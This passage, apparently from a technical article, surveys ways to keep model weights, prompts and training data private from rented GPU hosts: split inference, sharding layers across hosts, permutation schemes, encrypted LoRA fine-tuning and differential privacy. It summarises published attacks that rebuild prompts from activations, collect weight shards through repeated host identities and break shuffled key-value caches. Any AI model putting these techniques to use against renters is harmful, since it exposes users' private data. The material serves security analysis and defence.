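Another approach, which needs less computation, is to run part of the model on the renter's own computer. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations or hidden states, to the next. The renter can run the first layers locally and send only the activations to the host, so the text of the prompt never leaves the renter's computer.

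*Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) describes a design in which the renter's device needs to hold only the embedding layer, the table that turns tokens into numbers. In Llama 2 7B, that layer contains about 1.9% of the weights, so the host gets the other 98.1%. A renter who wants to hide the weights has to keep many more layers on their own device. If that device holds half the layers, it also does half the computation, which removes much of the reason to rent a GPU.

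### Spreading layers over several hosts

The renter can also give each host a different group of layers. With *S* equal groups, each host gets 1/*S* of the weights. The table shows how much one operator collects by running several of the hosts.

| Number of hosts | Share of the weights per host | Size for a 16 GB model | Operator with two hosts | Operator with four hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 8 GB | 100% | 100% |
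| 4 | 25% | 4 GB | 50% | 100% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 2 GB | 25% | 50% |

For a fine-tuned public model, even a partial copy may be useful, because the thief can fill the gaps with the original layers.

Every token has to pass through all the hosts in turn. With eight hosts and a delay of 25 milliseconds between them, the network alone adds 200 milliseconds per token and limits a single conversation to five tokens a second.

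An operator doesn't need to run all the hosts at once. Hosts come and go, and someone who keeps rejoining under new names can collect the groups one by one. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, analyze this threat for networks that train and run models on strangers' machines. Suppose the operator owns a share *p* of the machines, the network keeps *R* copies of each group, and it reassigns machines at random *T* times. The chance that the operator has held every group at least once is then

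(1 − (1 − *p*)^(*R* · *T*))^*S*

With 1% of the machines, two copies and eight groups, that chance is about 3% after 50 reassignments and 95% after 250. A marketplace renter who restarts an eight-host job daily would reach 250 reassignments in less than a year.

Long and colleagues' countermeasure is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. Neighboring hosts regularly agree on a random matrix *T*. One multiplies its outgoing weights by *T*, the next multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse of *T*, and the two changes cancel:

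(*V* · *T*) · (*T*⁻¹ · *U*) = *V* · *U*

Groups that the operator copied at different times no longer fit together. By the paper's approximation, the operator in the example above would have about a 1 in 600,000 chance of getting a matching set even after 10,000 changes. A change every 30 seconds slowed the model by 3%. Repairing a mismatched set by further training took at least 60% as much text as training from scratch.

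This is a serious obstacle for a thief, but it assumes that no attacker controls more than a small share of the network and that hosts discard each matrix after use. A small renter can't easily ensure either. A renter who picks four hosts from a marketplace may pick the same person four times, and that person would then hold all the weights without needing to repair them. The method also protects only the weights, not the prompts.

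### Rebuilding prompts from activations

Activations preserve the prompt almost perfectly. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) cites a proof that different inputs almost always produce different activations. Someone with a copy of a public model can therefore check guesses about the prompt against the activations a host received.

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Using activations from six depths in each model, the attack recovered between 99.7% and 100% of 1,000 prompts without any wrong tokens. Recovering a 50-token prompt typically took about two minutes. Running more layers locally made almost no difference, since the attack worked nearly as well at layer 26 as at layer 1.

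The host can do this without interfering with the job. In *What Does the Server See?*, the server follows the protocol and uses only what it normally receives. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) shows that hosts who each hold some of the layers can also reconstruct prompts. Lyu, Cao and colleagues inferred sensitive personal attributes of users from activations, without the full text, in *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*.

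Private weights in the home layers make the attack harder, because the host can't check guesses directly, but they don't prevent it. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out that an attacker can train a small second model to turn activations back into text.

### Scrambled activations

Several schemes try to fix this by shuffling the activations before the host sees them. PermLLM uses multi-party computation and avoids its slowest steps by shuffling. STIP also shuffles the weights, so the server never receives the developer's original model. Centaur adds secret sharing to STIP's approach. All three papers argue that there are far too many possible shuffles for anyone to try them all.

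Thomas and colleagues showed that an attacker can recover shuffled prompts without trying every possible ordering. They recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of prompts perfectly, even after shuffling both the order of the tokens and the numbers representing each token, as PermLLM does. STIP and Centaur also keep the embedding layer from the server, but they explain how a server could get around that.

Shuffling also protects the weights only weakly. The shuffled model has to run on the host's machine, so a host who copies it gets a working model that lacks only its input layer.

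Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, found a related flaw in KV-Cloak, a scheme for protecting the key-value cache, where a model keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens. A block of 16 tokens can be shuffled into about 21 trillion orders, but for certain inputs that an attacker can choose, these orders produce only 16 distinguishable results. That was enough to work out the scheme's reusable secrets and then read other customers' caches.

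The attack recovered every token in 3,000 real prompts, though not their order, and a language model could then restore much of the meaning. In a separate test with invented passwords, card numbers and similar values, the attack picked the right value out of 100 candidates 97.5% of the time. The attacker must be able to read the stored caches and send requests that the system protects with the same secrets, and a GPU host could probably do both.

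Yi and colleagues confirmed the flaw in two other schemes, including PermLLM, and recommended replacing scrambling with standard encryption. Encryption protects a cache in storage, but it doesn't protect the cache from the host of the GPU that uses it.

*Hidden No More* (2025), the conference version of the paper by Thomas and colleagues, proposes a faster multi-party scheme called Cascade and reports that it withstands their own attack and earlier ones. These results are better evidence of security than a count of possible shuffles, but they cover only known attacks. A renter with something valuable to hide would be safer waiting until others have tried to break Cascade.

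### Limiting what each worker sees in training

For training, the renter can split the data instead of the model. *DATABRIGHT* (Dao, Alistarh and colleagues, 2018) describes a marketplace in which a few trusted machines hand out work to many untrusted GPUs. No untrusted worker may see more than 5% of the training set, so that nobody can record the whole set and resell it.

At a limit of 5% of the data per worker, the job needs at least 20 workers, and an operator who runs ten of them under different names can collect half the data. Even 5% is a lot when the data is personal, since each worker could read 50,000 records in a set of a million medical records.

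Every worker normally gets the whole model as well. DataBright can therefore split the model between workers, which lengthened one pass through the training data from 193 to 225 minutes in a test with two GPUs. To catch cheating, it can also give three groups of workers the same calculation and compare their answers. This protects correctness but weakens confidentiality, because three times as many strangers see each piece of data. Together, the two options require about six times as much computing as ordinary training.

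Some designs keep the training data on the renter's own machines and exchange only activations and gradients (the values used to update the model's weights). *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) tests what an observer can learn at the point where a model is split. Activations cross that point during both training and use. Training also sends gradients across it, and because gradients carry information about the examples that produced them, they give an attacker more clues about which words a document contains. Training this way therefore exposes more information than only running the finished model.

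### Encrypted fine-tuning with the adapter at home

The cryptographic approach that best fits a typical renter comes from the encryption company Zama. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, split each step of fine-tuning so that the host handles only the public base model:

*y* = *W* · *x* + *B* · *A* · *x*

The renter encrypts the input *x*, and the host multiplies the encrypted input by the public weights *W*. The renter's computer decrypts the result and adds the private adapter's output, *B* · *A* · *x*. The host never receives the adapter and sees the data and gradients only in encrypted form. Because the adapter is small, the renter doesn't need a powerful GPU.

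This division of labor protects much less without the encryption. Frery and colleagues note that two earlier designs sent readable activations to the cloud, and that one of them didn't keep the adapter confidential either.

The renter's computer has to stay online throughout, because it also does every calculation except the large multiplications. The test model, Llama 3.2 1B, has 16 layers, and each needs about four exchanges with the host. At 50 milliseconds per round trip, the network adds about 3.2 seconds to every pass through the model. Frery and colleagues showed that training works at this size, but they consider fully encrypted training, with no help from the renter's computer, too computationally demanding for large models at present.

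*VeilTune* (2026) covers a case in which one party owns the data, another owns the adapter, and neither wants to reveal what it owns to the other. Its threat model includes a data owner who slips extra sentences into the training batches to learn how the adapter responds. Hiding a model's weights doesn't stop someone who can see its answers from imitating it.

### Why differential privacy does not hide data from the host

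Differential privacy is a way to train a model so that the result reveals little about any one person in the data. The training program limits how much each example can change the model and adds random noise. In its basic form, the guarantee is that for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results *O*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) in *O*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) in *O*]

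where *M* is the training method and a smaller *ε* means stronger privacy. With *ε* = 0.1, one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%.

The guarantee applies to the output of training, so it protects patients from someone who later queries the finished model. The program needs the original records in memory before it can add noise, so a host can still copy the file exactly as the renter uploaded it.

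A renter can protect data from the host by adding noise to it before uploading. But each record then needs enough noise to hide its contents, which usually makes the data much less useful for training.

### Sending nothing secret

The simplest approach is to send only public weights and data, so the host gains nothing by copying them. This slows the work very little, and the renter doesn't have to trust a chip maker or a new cryptographic scheme. The host still learns which model the renter uses and for what purpose, and can read any private code the renter sends.

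This leaves a gap for training, because the result is new even when all the inputs are public, and the host can copy the finished adapter. If the adapter came from public data and a standard method, the host could have made it anyway, so copying it saves only the cost of the computing. A renter can therefore do the long, general part of the training on rented machines and the final part, with private data, on a trusted one.

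Synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, extends the idea to renters whose data is private. The renter has to generate it on a trusted machine. A generator trained on real records can memorize some and reproduce them word for word. Differential privacy is useful at this stage because the host sees only the generator's output. Even perfectly anonymous synthetic data can still reveal business information, such as typical prices or the most common complaints, because the training depends on those patterns.

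Lin and Zhang's design for a peer-to-peer network, the Open Inference Market, largely takes this route. It uses none of the cryptographic or scrambling methods to hide prompts from workers, and it first targets work that outsiders may read, such as translation, summaries and data labeling. Its public log records a fingerprint of each prompt and answer, not the text.

The network's audits also expose prompts, because an auditor needs the original prompt to re-run a job. The network chooses which jobs to audit only after the worker has delivered the answer, so the service has to keep prompts for a while even when no audit follows. Lin and Zhang restrict access to the stored prompts, delete them after the period for disputes and tell users about the arrangement.

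The paper also acknowledges that its calculation of when cheating is profitable counts only the computing a dishonest worker saves. A worker who can resell prompts earns more, and the usual rate of audits may no longer deter other cheating. The paper gives this as the reason for keeping private jobs off outside machines.

Lin and Zhang present BeeNet, a live network, as an early example. Its operator says it sorts jobs by sensitivity before sending them out. Lin and Zhang sent it 32 requests in October 2026, and all succeeded, but they couldn't check how the system works internally. A customer with a sensitive prompt therefore has to trust the operator to keep it off a stranger's computer.
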